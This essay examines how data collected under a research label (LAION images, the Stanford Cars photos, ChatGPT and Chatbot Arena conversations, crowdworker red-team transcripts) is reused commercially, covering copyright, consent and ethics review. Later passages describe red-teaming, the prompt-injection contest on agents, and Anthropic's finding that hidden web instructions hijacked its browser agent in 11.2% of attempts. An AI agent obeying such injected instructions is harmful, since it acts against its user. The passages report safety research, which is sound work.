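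German law excludes a research organisation only if a company it works with has both decisive influence and preferential access to the results. An open dataset gives everyone the same access, so a sponsor could strongly influence what researchers collect without triggering the exclusion, as long as the researchers publish everything. The rule deals with private arrangements, like the one between Memorial Sloan Kettering and Paige, better than it deals with a company that pays for a public resource because it expects to be the biggest user.

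Lawyers disagree about how far the appeal ruling reaches. Bird & Bird read it as confirming that Article 4 also covers training generative models. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* limits the ruling to creating datasets. The Federal Court's description supports the narrower reading, since the Hamburg judges considered it irrelevant whether later training would also count as mining.

The Federal Court heard Kneschke's further appeal on September 3, 2026. His lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, because mining means analysing large quantities of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining, according to the AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, stressed that the case concerned only the dataset, not any models trained on it. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright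 reform*, described the judges as poised to refer the dispute to the EU's highest court. They are due to announce a decision on December 17, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

### Why companies can't borrow the research exception

The Hamburg judges ruled on copies that LAION made. Fabian Reinholz, a German lawyer, told Law360 (2024) after the first ruling that it was not a general approval for using copyrighted works to train AI. A company that trains on LAION-5B makes new copies when it downloads the pictures, and if it does so for its own products, it is hardly a non-commercial research organisation. It would have to rely on Article 4 and respect any valid reservation, regardless of what LAION was allowed to do. This argument seems right, and particularly strong for a dataset made of links.

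The company would not necessarily lose. In November 2025 a Munich court took a restrictive view in a case about song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. The judges accepted that Article 4 covers copies made in compiling training data, but not those made in training the model itself, according to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), a database of Bavarian law. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the judges considered a model that has memorised a song to contain a copy of it. An appeal is pending.

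A year later Szpunar took the opposite view in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He thought the questions about training were hypothetical, since nothing indicated that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but he addressed them anyway. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports his conclusion that Article 4 usually permits training on protected works, provided developers don't take them from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, but they often follow such opinions.

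If they do so here, the research label will be worth less to European developers than Baio feared. A company could train on most of the open web in its own name. The main legal advantage a research organisation has over it is freedom to ignore reservations, and that freedom wouldn't extend to the company. The company would still save the cost of finding and filtering billions of pictures, which copyright law doesn't require it to reimburse.

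### Purpose and market harm in American fair use

US copyright law has no separate exception for data mining. A developer who copies without permission usually claims fair use, and a judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer took, and the effect on the market for the work. The statute lists research and scholarship among the purposes that may be fair, but neither guarantees success. A commercial purpose counts against the developer. It helps if the use is "transformative", meaning it does something substantially different from the original. In a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, the Supreme Court held that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. A company therefore can't simply rely on a university's defence in the US either.

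The first decision on fair use and AI training data went against the developer, according to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. In February 2025, Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of court cases to train a rival legal search tool (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). An appeals court also rejected Ross's defence in September 2026, but distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to the *Rio Times* article *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

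Two federal judges in California ruled for developers of generative AI in June 2025, for different reasons. William Alsup considered Anthropic's training on books highly transformative. He dismissed the authors' fear of competing books by comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* He wrote that harm to the market matters more than the purpose of the copying, and that a product able to flood a market with competing works could severely damage it. Meta won mainly because the authors who sued had produced too little evidence of such harm.

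Chhabria's approach could count against universities. A research purpose helps under the first fair use factor, but a university that gives away photographs companies would otherwise license may harm the market more than a company that keeps its copies private. Alsup's approach would give more weight to the purpose of training, but he still held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated books. The company later settled those claims for $1.5 billion.

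### EVOX v. Stanford

EVOX, a car photography business, sued Stanford University on December 31, 2024, according to *Stanford University sued for copyright infringement* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI and copyright. EVOX Productions' *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that Stanford's AI researchers collected the company's photographs from commercial websites to develop a computer program, then put 11,364 of them online for anyone to download. It also alleges that, as recently as January 2023, Stanford was offering 225 of the company's photographs in a collection called the Stanford Cars Dataset.

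EVOX names Sighthound, which sells number-plate recognition software, as a company that benefited from the Stanford Cars data. Sighthound publicly said that it got better results than earlier methods after fine-tuning its model on the data. EVOX also lists nine other websites that offered copies of the pictures. In its later lawsuit, EVOX alleges that people have downloaded the dataset at least 90,000 times from Hugging Face alone. If that is right, Stanford could do little now by taking down its own links.

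In July 2025, federal judge Noël Wise let EVOX proceed with its claim that Stanford itself had infringed copyright by copying, distributing and displaying the pictures. *The Race Isn't Over*, on the BYU Copyright Blog, reports that she dismissed a second claim, that Stanford was responsible for infringement by people who downloaded the pictures, but allowed EVOX to amend it. EVOX then added allegations that Stanford had encouraged the copying and could have prevented it with a password.

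Stanford's defence is fair use. Its lawyers filed their answer in March 2026, and arguments over whether the judge can decide the case without a trial were due to begin in December. EVOX doesn't concede that building a dataset and training a research model are fair, but says they are not the focus of its claim. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Was ImageNet offered illegally* (2026) questions this position, since it treats research as the only reason for compiling and sharing such data. The post says the lawsuit is about ImageNet, a much larger and more famous Stanford collection, but EVOX's complaint names the Stanford Cars Dataset.

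EVOX's own complaint contains some of the best evidence for Stanford. EVOX accepts that researchers normally publish their data so that others can test their methods, and says Stanford shared the pictures for that purpose. But it objects that Stanford could not confirm that the people downloading them were academics. That is a fair criticism of an open link, because scientists could have checked the work just as well if the download had required a password. Judging by MegaFace, requiring people to agree to terms on a form would not have kept companies out, but it would have given Stanford a list of who had the data and what they had promised.

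### What outsiders learn from open datasets

Baio could make his charge only because WebVid and LAION's datasets were public. He and the programmer Simon Willison had already built a search tool for 12 million of the images behind Stable Diffusion so that artists could look for their own work. A company that collects its own data can avoid such scrutiny by disclosing nothing about the data. *Large image datasets* (2020) strongly criticizes how researchers assemble these collections but credits ImageNet for being open to examination.

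Outside researchers can also check a public dataset for harmful material, which they cannot do with a company's private collection. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

This is a strong argument for letting outsiders inspect training data, but a weaker one for letting anyone sell what they make from it. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of an earlier LAION dataset, argues that closing a dataset after criticism is often a step backwards, but also recommends a stricter licence for use outside research. Given the record of the face datasets, a licence alone probably would not work. Controlled access would probably work better, although whoever runs it could turn away critics as well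 as companies.

### The people in the pictures

These lawsuits are almost entirely about copyright, which normally belongs to the photographer or the photographer's employer. The person photographed usually has no say. Flickr users who chose a Creative Commons licence gave permission as photographers, often for pictures of other people's faces or of their own children. The students Duke filmed had no copyright in the footage. EVOX's photographs mostly show cars, so even a complete victory over Stanford would not establish anything about the consent of people in photographs.

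Research datasets used in commercial AI models can include patients' photographs. In September 2022, *Ars Technica* reported that an artist who uses the name Lapine had searched LAION-5B and found pictures of her face that her doctor had taken in 2013. She had signed a form allowing him to keep them in her medical file. He had since died, and she did not know how they had reached the web.

Lapine has very little recourse under copyright law, because the rights to the pictures probably belong to the doctor's practice. If the practice had posted them deliberately, without reserving its rights, a European developer might be able to copy them lawfully under Article 4. Her objection is about privacy and medical confidentiality, which copyright exceptions don't settle. In Europe she could turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has its own research provisions.

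Removing names from a face dataset doesn't protect the people in it, because their faces can still identify them. SACHRP had good reason to reject the claim that a training photograph isn't "about" the person in it, since face datasets are made to train systems to tell people apart. The Common Rule might still give Lapine's pictures little protection, because it exempts secondary research on publicly available identifiable information. The exemption doesn't require anyone to ask how a photograph from a medical file became public.

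## ChatGPT and Chatbot Arena, launched as research

Users of ChatGPT and Chatbot Arena typed in the data themselves, unlike most people in the face datasets, who didn't know anyone was collecting their pictures. Both websites were free, and their operators called them research. OpenAI, which already sold access to its models, wanted to learn how people would use ChatGPT. Chatbot Arena was a university project in which visitors compared two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. Both have since become large businesses. Their terms allowed most of what followed, but it is less clear that users expected it.

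### What OpenAI told its first users

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it wanted "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses", and that the chatbot would be free "during the research preview". It asked people to report harmful or mistaken answers and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credit for its paid services. It also called the launch a "research release" and the latest step in its "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems in stages and applying the lessons from each release to the next.

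OpenAI staff seem to have taken this description literally. Willison (2023) quotes an account in which they bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president announced a million within five days. "Low-key research preview" became an office joke, and employees printed it on laptop stickers. The account also says that many staff who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not realise the launch had happened, whereas a university planning a study of a million people would normally have had to tell its ethics board first.

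New users saw a short notice, preserved in a user's notes on Scrapbox's *ChatGPT* page. OpenAI told them that it wanted outside feedback to "improve our systems and make them safer", that its trainers might review conversations, and that users should not share sensitive information. In January 2023, Penn (2023) warned his audience in *You Ask, I Answer* that the company logged everything they typed. He read out OpenAI's answer that it would use conversations for training.

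This was better notice than most people in the earlier cases received. Lacks and the Royal Free's patients were told nothing, whereas anyone who read three sentences on OpenAI's site knew that the company might read their chats and learn from them. But OpenAI did not mention a plan to sell ChatGPT in either the announcement or the notice. A careful reader might have guessed that the company was thinking about charging later, since it said ChatGPT was free "during" the preview.

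### Subscriptions and the right to refuse training

OpenAI began charging nine weeks after launching ChatGPT. In *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (February 1, 2023), the company offered faster answers and access at busy times for $20 a month, and described what it had learned from the research preview. Free access continued, so early users kept the access they already had.

Whether OpenAI could train on someone's conversations depended on how that person reached the model. ScanCode LicenseDB (2023), a catalogue of software licences, keeps a copy of OpenAI's terms from March 2023. Under those terms, OpenAI did not use content from its API, the paid interface developers use to build on its models, to improve its services. It could use content from its other services, including both the free and Plus versions of ChatGPT.

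Users could refuse to let OpenAI train on their inputs, but doing so was awkward at first. They had to fill in an opt-out form, according to the law firm Proskauer's *OpenAI Eases Procedure to Opt Out of Inputs Being Used for Training*. On April 25, 2023, OpenAI added a switch to the settings menu. OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* explained that anyone who used the switch also gave up their chat history, and that the company still kept new conversations for 30 days in case it needed to check them for abuse.

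*ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade*, an article on the technology site BGR, calls this first version "pretty terrible". OpenAI later let people keep their history while refusing training, but the article's writer had to hunt for the option and then make a specific request. The company did not offer both without those steps until late April 2024, almost 17 months after ChatGPT's launch.

Businesses got better terms sooner. In its *Business terms* (2023), from August of that year, OpenAI promised not to use customers' content to develop or improve its services. The company may still train on conversations from individual accounts unless the user opts out, but it does not train on content from its business products. Large customers have lawyers who read the terms and can switch to another provider, which probably explains most of the difference.

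Opting out covers only new conversations. Someone who started using the preview in its first week and first found the opt-out setting in April 2023 had already given OpenAI nearly five months of conversations, and could not withdraw them by changing the setting.

### The label in law, and the Italian fine

Calling ChatGPT a research preview seems to have had almost no legal effect. OpenAI was a private company, so without federal support the Common Rule would not have applied, whatever it called the launch. The company relied on its terms of use for permission to use the conversations. US regulators attach consequences to some similar labels, such as "research use only" on a diagnostic test, but no comparable rule covers chatbots. The label may have helped OpenAI in practice, because people forgive mistakes more readily in an experiment than in a finished product.

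In Europe, data protection law applied to the preview as it does to any other online service. On March 20, 2023, a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* dates the start of the case by Italy's regulator, the Garante, to March 30. The Garante issued an emergency ban, and less than four weeks later OpenAI introduced a setting that let users opt out of training.

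In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" and did not properly inform them, according to *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The regulator also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, as Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports. The campaign was arguably more useful than the fine to people who had used the preview without understanding it.

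A court in Rome suspended the Italian regulator's decision in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026. The next day, before the judge had published her reasons, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision. After she published them, PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reported that she had found only that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, not that OpenAI was innocent. The ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment normally leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but later set one up in Ireland.

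In WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers confirm that the judgment overturned both the fine and the order to run a media campaign. The judgment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for training on the preview's conversations. The temporary ban in 2023 probably did more for users than the fine, because it pressured OpenAI while the company was still deciding what choices to give them.

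### Research previews that people pay for

OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 as a free research preview, but in 2025 it used the same label for products offered to paying customers. In January it released Operator, an agent that could use websites on a person's behalf, to subscribers paying $200 a month. In February it released GPT-4.5, a new language model, to those subscribers and to developers who paid for each use. In May it released Codex, a coding agent, to its paying customers.

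Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used the phrase similarly. It released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a "limited research preview" in February 2025 and charged users by usage. In January 2026 it launched Cowork, an agent for office tasks, as a research preview for subscribers to its most expensive individual plan.

By then the phrase mostly meant a product that works but isn't finished, which software companies used to call a beta version. It can still be a useful warning. In August 2025, when Anthropic began testing a version of Claude that operates a web browser, it reported that in its own tests hidden instructions on web pages could hijack the agent in 11.2% of attempts, even with its defences on. A subscriber who knows this can decide whether to give the agent access to her email, but the people who write to her have no say in that decision, and a label on the product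 doesn't inform them of the risk.

Anthropic changed its rules on training that same month, but did not describe the change as research. Until then it had generally not trained on consumer conversations, with exceptions such as feedback. On August 28, 2025, it told users of its free and paid individual plans they would have to choose whether to let it train on their new chats and coding sessions. If they agreed, it would keep the data for up to five years instead of 30 days. It gave existing users until September 28 to choose, then extended the deadline to October 8. It again excluded business customers.

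Anthropic handled this change of terms better than most organisations in this history in one respect, because it asked existing users directly and kept old chats out of training unless someone reopened them. However, it showed users a large "Accept" button above a smaller switch already set to "on". Many people click through such notices without reading them, so a high acceptance rate would be weak evidence of what users wanted. Anthropic could just as easily have built a notice with no option preselected.

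### Chatbot Arena as a university project

Chatbot Arena came from LMSYS, a group that began in 2023 as a collaboration between several universities, including Berkeley and Stanford. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which LMSYS posted that May, gave the group's first ranking and invited "the entire community" to contribute models, ask questions and vote.

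An undated copy of the site's code on Hugging Face includes early terms of service. LMSYS called the service a "research preview" in these terms too, and reserved the right to distribute conversations under a Creative Commons Attribution licence or a similar one. That licence lets anyone reuse material commercially if they give credit. Users had therefore agreed to commercial use from early on, but only those who knew the licence would have realised it.

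LMSYS soon began publishing what it collected, starting in July 2023 with 33,000 conversations and users' votes on them. *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (LMSYS, 2023) called the data "highly valuable", citing an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on human preference data for Llama 2. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues then published a million conversations from about 210,000 IP addresses in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), and treated acceptance of the terms as consent. Users did not have to register, which protected their privacy but left LMSYS with no obvious way to contact the people whose conversations it was publishing.

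The researchers had good reason to publish the conversations, because companies with popular chatbots rarely share what their users ask, and outside academics had little to study. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations that contained personal information, and used the rest to build safety tests and a tool for detecting harmful content. They also trained a model on 45,000 of the conversations that performed almost as well as Vicuna, the group's own chatbot, and a company could train one the same way. The dataset's licence allows commercial as well as research use but forbids passing the data on or trying to identify anyone, according to *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), a later study that used the dataset.

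### From gifts to investors

LMSYS (2024) told users in its policy for Chatbot Arena that the site was "only funded by gifts" and that the gifts came with no conditions. Zheng and colleagues thank supporters including Google, whose models the site ranked, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

LMSYS became a nonprofit in September 2024 and now lists Chatbot Arena as a project that has "graduated". In April 2025 its organisers announced that they were forming a company, then called LMArena. A month later they raised $100 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. That September they began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. In January 2026 they raised another $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation and shortened the company's name to Arena.

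One of the early donors now owns part of the company, as does the university where much of the work began, though nothing suggests that the early gifts came with secret conditions. The people who cast the votes have no stake, but they did get free access to models they would otherwise have had to pay for. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, describes Arena's approach as collecting "human preference data from real-world interactions", which means that customers are paying for the votes.

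The terms have changed as well. Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), users give Arena a permanent, irrevocable licence to their conversations, including the right to "derive revenue" from them. Arena and the AI companies whose models it hosts can use the conversations to improve their products. Arena's *Privacy Policy* warns that those companies may see and use personal information people share. Users may not sell or commercially exploit the answers they receive.

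Both sets of terms allowed commercial use, so the bigger change is in who can benefit. In 2023 LMSYS reserved the right to publish conversations for anyone to reuse, and a student could use what it published as freely as Google could. Arena now decides what to publish and what to keep for itself and its customers. On one part of its site, Arena still tells visitors that it collects their prompts "for research purposes". This is true, since Arena publishes some data and studies, but a visitor who read only that line would not learn that she was contributing to a business.

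### The "Leaderboard Illusion" study

By 2025 developers were advertising their Arena rankings, and Willison (*Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, 2025) thought the scores were influencing billions of dollars of investment. That April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the site favoured a few large companies. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this.

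"The Leaderboard Illusion" draws on records of about two million Chatbot Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It also uses 5,800 comparisons collected from the site between January and March 2025 to trace anonymous models to the developers testing them in secret. Meta had 27 private versions on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had 10, and university laboratories had none. A developer could see how each version scored and publish only the best score.

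Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and estimates the chance that it beats model j as:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. Because the site estimates strengths from a limited number of votes, each estimate is partly luck. If a developer tests N versions and publishes the highest score, the published score will on average be higher than that of a single version submitted once:

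E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

Here β̂ₖ is the estimated skill of version k. Some of the gain is luck, and some comes from picking a version that Arena's voters really prefer.

The size of the gain is much less certain. The researchers give two estimates from a simulation, about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, which can't both be right. They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

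Arena's *Our response* disputes most of this. The organisers point out that the simulation depends on an amount of variation that the researchers chose. They calculate that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. They also note that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. They are right on these points, and the study's evidence for a large and lasting distortion of scores is fairly weak.

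Arena's reply is less convincing about whether the practice was public. Arena did publish its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, as it says, but that policy describes how to test "a model" and does not mention that a company could test dozens and choose among them. In the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would explicitly allow several versions, which implies that the existing one did not. It also promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, to label the winner's score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

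### Who received the prompts

For the people who supplied the data, who received their questions matters more than the scores. In 2024, LMSYS told users that it would share up to 20% of the votes with developers and later with everyone else. But developers who served their models through their own APIs could already see and keep every prompt visitors sent to those models.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 models whose weights anyone could download received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. The organisers objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total, but this is close to the study's combined figure of 38.6% for its two categories of open model.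 Arena says it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them. Visitors probably do, but the practice also sends more data to the companies that already have the most.

To measure the effect of training on Arena data, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of that data they included. With none, the model beat a comparable Llama model in 23.5% of comparisons on a test built from Arena prompts. With 30% Arena data it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena replied that the experiment shows nothing about the live site because another AI model had judged the answers. This objection goes too far, since the test's results usually match the live rankings closely, but the experiment doesn't prove that any company trained this way.

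People who voted on Chatbot Arena in March 2025 may have believed they were helping the public find out which AI was best, and in part they were. They may also have been helping Meta choose which of 27 unreleased model versions to put forward, work that companies otherwise pay testers to do.

### Whether users would have acted differently

Nobody seems to have asked the early users of either service this question. ChatGPT kept growing after OpenAI started selling subscriptions, and Arena claimed five million monthly users in January 2026, eight months after it took investors' money. But many of those users joined later, and others may never have noticed the change. Leaving also would not have recovered their old conversations.

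The biobank surveys suggest that some users would have minded, since people trusted university researchers far more than companies. But chatbot users differ from tissue donors because they get something useful back within seconds. A person who came to Chatbot Arena for free access to GPT-4 would probably have voted on answers no matter who owned the site. Someone who spent evenings writing difficult questions for a university project has more reason to feel used.

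Zheng and colleagues also say that most of Arena's early users were researchers and hobbyists interested in the latest models, who were more likely than most people to know what a Creative Commons licence allows. ChatGPT quickly drew a much wider public. A person might happily try out a commercial chatbot but not tell it about her divorce, so for these users the more important question may be what they would have typed if they had seen ChatGPT as a commercial product.

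Either company could test whether the word "research" affects what users share. It could show the word to some new visitors and tell others plainly that it sells products built with their conversations, then compare how many stay, what they ask and how many refuse to let their conversations be used for training. When biobank investigators compared broad and study-specific consent in this way, the wording made almost no difference to how many people were willing to join. A similar result here would be good evidence that users don't mind the commercial use. A large drop in sharing among those given the plain statement would mean that the company had been collecting data people would not have given without the word "research".

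## Red-teamers and crowdworkers whose work is reused

Early ChatGPT users supplied data while asking their own questions, but red-teamers and crowdworkers (people who do short tasks online for pay) produce it on request, usually for money or the chance of a prize. Most know they are helping to improve an AI system, but they may not know how often other people will reuse a piece of their work or who will profit from it.

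### What one transcript can become

In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to talk to its experimental chatbots and try to make them say harmful things. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that workers saw two possible replies at each turn and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

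A transcript like this first shows the developer a fault. Anthropic also used many of the workers' choices to train a preference model, which scores how harmful a reply is. One version of the chatbot drafted 16 replies and discarded all but the two that the model scored as least harmful. Anthropic trained another version to write replies that scored well. It then published 38,961 attacks for other researchers to study.

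Some companies also sell products built on red-teamers' work. Gray Swan, a security company founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University, runs public contests in which people try to make AI models misbehave. It also sells Shade, which automatically attacks a customer's AI to find weaknesses, and Cygnal, which blocks suspicious inputs as they arrive. In *Close the AI Attack Surface*, Gray Swan tells customers that research from the contests "directly trains the models inside Shade and Cygnal".

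Text that a red-teamer or crowdworker wrote in a few minutes can become a bug report, a row in a public dataset, training data and part of a commercial safety filter. If the writer later objects, the company can delete the text, but a filter already trained on it would keep working as before, much like the polygenic scores built with UK Biobank data.

### When a crowdworker is a human subject

Under the Common Rule, a person is a human subject only if researchers obtain information about that person. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that most cases depend on the word "about". In one of their examples, researchers paid some workers 15 cents for each question they wrote, and offered others another 15 cents for every question that fooled an AI model. Those workers were subjects because the researchers were studying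 how each payment scheme changed their behaviour. People who wrote seven truths and seven lies for a study of how deception varies with age and gender were also subjects.

When workers label data, the labels they produce aren't about the workers themselves. For example, when a team hires people to mark the parts of speech in a text to train a model, the team learns about language.

Kaushik and colleagues support this by comparing crowdworkers with researchers. Researchers sometimes label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks this makes them human subjects. They argue that a crowdworker who does the same task should also count as part of the research team, because otherwise every laboratory assistant who helps produce data would be a human subject.

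University ethics boards differ on what counts as human subjects research. Whittier College tells its researchers that interviews about things or policies, such as cafeteria menus, may not count. Loyola University counts any project that interacts with participants and will publish the data.

Of 703 crowdsourcing papers at leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020, only 14 described ethics review or an exemption. Many of the other studies probably used workers only to label data, so the figure doesn't show widespread rule-breaking. But Kaushik and colleagues say that researchers can't declare their own work exempt. If a team at a university bound by the Common Rule studied the workers themselves without asking its ethics board, it broke the rules even if the study was harmless.

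### How splitting a study avoids review

Suppose a university team pays 300 people to provoke a chatbot into giving abusive replies. The team analyses only the chatbot's replies, then publishes the conversations with a number in place of each worker's name. A year later, a second team downloads the conversations and studies the workers, looking at who used racist language most readily and how quickly each person turned to threats.

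The Common Rule counts people as subjects when researchers both interact with them and study them, or handle identifiable private information about them. The first team only interacted with the workers, and the second studied them without meeting them or having their names. On Kaushik and colleagues' reading, neither team may need review, although a single team that did all of this in one study would. A single team could also avoid review by splitting the work into two research plans.

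Several groups have published language datasets with anonymous worker numbers. In 2019, Mor Geva and colleagues used such data to train models that predicted which worker had written a text. They wanted to know whether AI models were learning the habits of particular workers instead of the task. The same method could reveal more embarrassing things if someone applied it to red-team transcripts.

Removing the names limits the damage the second study can do, but nobody independent has checked how the first team treated the workers, including whether it warned them about what they would see. Kaushik and colleagues would add the word "releases" to the Common Rule's definition. A team that collects information directly from people and plans to publish it would then need approval first, even for anonymous data that others could use to study those people.

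That change would not stop a team that writes two plans and keeps the data to itself, so they also suggest that boards review related studies together. Joint review would be harder, because AI researchers often think of new questions only after they have the data. How well the loophole works also depends on the university. Loyola's test would already cover the first team, because it interacted with people and published the results.

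### Facebook's emotional contagion study

A much larger experiment had already avoided university review because a company and a university divided the work. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. It hid some positive posts from one group, some negative posts from another, and random posts from comparison groups. Software then counted the positive and negative words in what the users wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words and more positive ones.

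Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell. All three had helped to design it, but Facebook ran the experiment and Kramer analysed the data. Cornell's ethics board concluded that Hancock had not directly engaged in human research, because Facebook had conducted the experiment independently and Hancock had seen only results, not data on identifiable individuals. Cornell therefore did not review the study, and Facebook was not required to review it because it is a private company.

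The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. The journal's editor later expressed concern that the study may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. *Human-Subjects Protections and Big Data*, a 2015 background paper from Data & Society, cites the study as a prominent example of looser consent replacing the traditional kind. The paper leaves open whether adjusting an algorithm to compare two versions of a website, as companies routinely do, counts as an intervention under the Common Rule.

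A full review might not have stopped the experiment. The risk to each user was probably small, and telling people in advance could have changed what they wrote, so a board might well have waived consent. But the board could have required Facebook to tell people afterwards, or to leave out children. By Cornell's reasoning, an academic could help an AI company design an experiment on its users without any review, as long as the company ran it and showed her only the results.

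### Anthropic's red-team dataset

Anthropic's red-teamers knew much more about what they were doing than Facebook's users did. The company recruited 324 people in the US, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. Ganguli and colleagues report that Mechanical Turk workers were paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. They could finish at least two sets of five in an hour, so they earned at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage. Upwork freelancers were paid $20 an hour. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks.

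Before the workers started, Anthropic told them that it would use the data for research to make other AI models less harmful, and that it might publish transcripts without their names. It also warned them not to enter their own personal information. This gave clear notice of publication, but the stated purpose could also describe a safety filter in a paid product, so a worker could not have told whether it covered the Claude models that Anthropic began selling in 2023. For anyone who wanted to withdraw consent later, the dataset's documentation only gives ways to contact the researchers.

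To limit workers' distress, Anthropic staff interviewed professionals who had experience protecting people from harmful content at large technology companies. The company then told workers what they might see, let them avoid any topic and encouraged them to take breaks. Upwork freelancers also read and labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks, on subjects including hate speech, violence and occasionally child abuse. They could preview and skip conversations, and they shared a chat channel with the researchers.

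These freelancers seem to have coped well. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated how upset they felt at 0.31 and how attentive at 1.73. But the ratings come from 49 responses by 15 people, who had the closest contact with the researchers and could leave if they disliked the work. Ganguli and colleagues say the people who wrote the attacks enjoyed the work too, but give no comparable ratings for them. The professionals had advised paying by the hour, because quotas add to the stress. On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic paid per set, and some workers responded by repeating one formula to get through more conversations.

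The company reviewed the ethics of the project informally and internally, as a private company was free to do. Yet the researchers also studied the workers. They estimated how good each one was at provoking harmful replies and surveyed 115 of them about their age, ethnicity, sexual orientation and other characteristics. By Kaushik and colleagues' test, this was information about the workers, so a university team would probably have had to consult its ethics board. The public dataset, which is very close to the first half of the split study, also gives each attacker a number, so outsiders can continue the analysis.

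According to the documentation, the data "should only be used for research purposes" and to build classifiers that detect harm. The files carry the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, so a company could legally build a filter from them and sell it. Anthropic put the cost of the crowdworkers at $60,000 or more, or at least $1.50 per attack, and saw publication as a public good for groups that could not afford to collect their own data. The researchers acknowledged that someone could use the data to train a more harmful model, and they regretted having to decide largely on their own whether to publish.

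### A public contest with prizes

Contestants do similar work without any guarantee of payment. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest on Gray Swan Arena, a contest site run by a different company from Chatbot Arena. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several leading AI developers sponsored the contest. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 AI models that were handling simulated emails, code and websites, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

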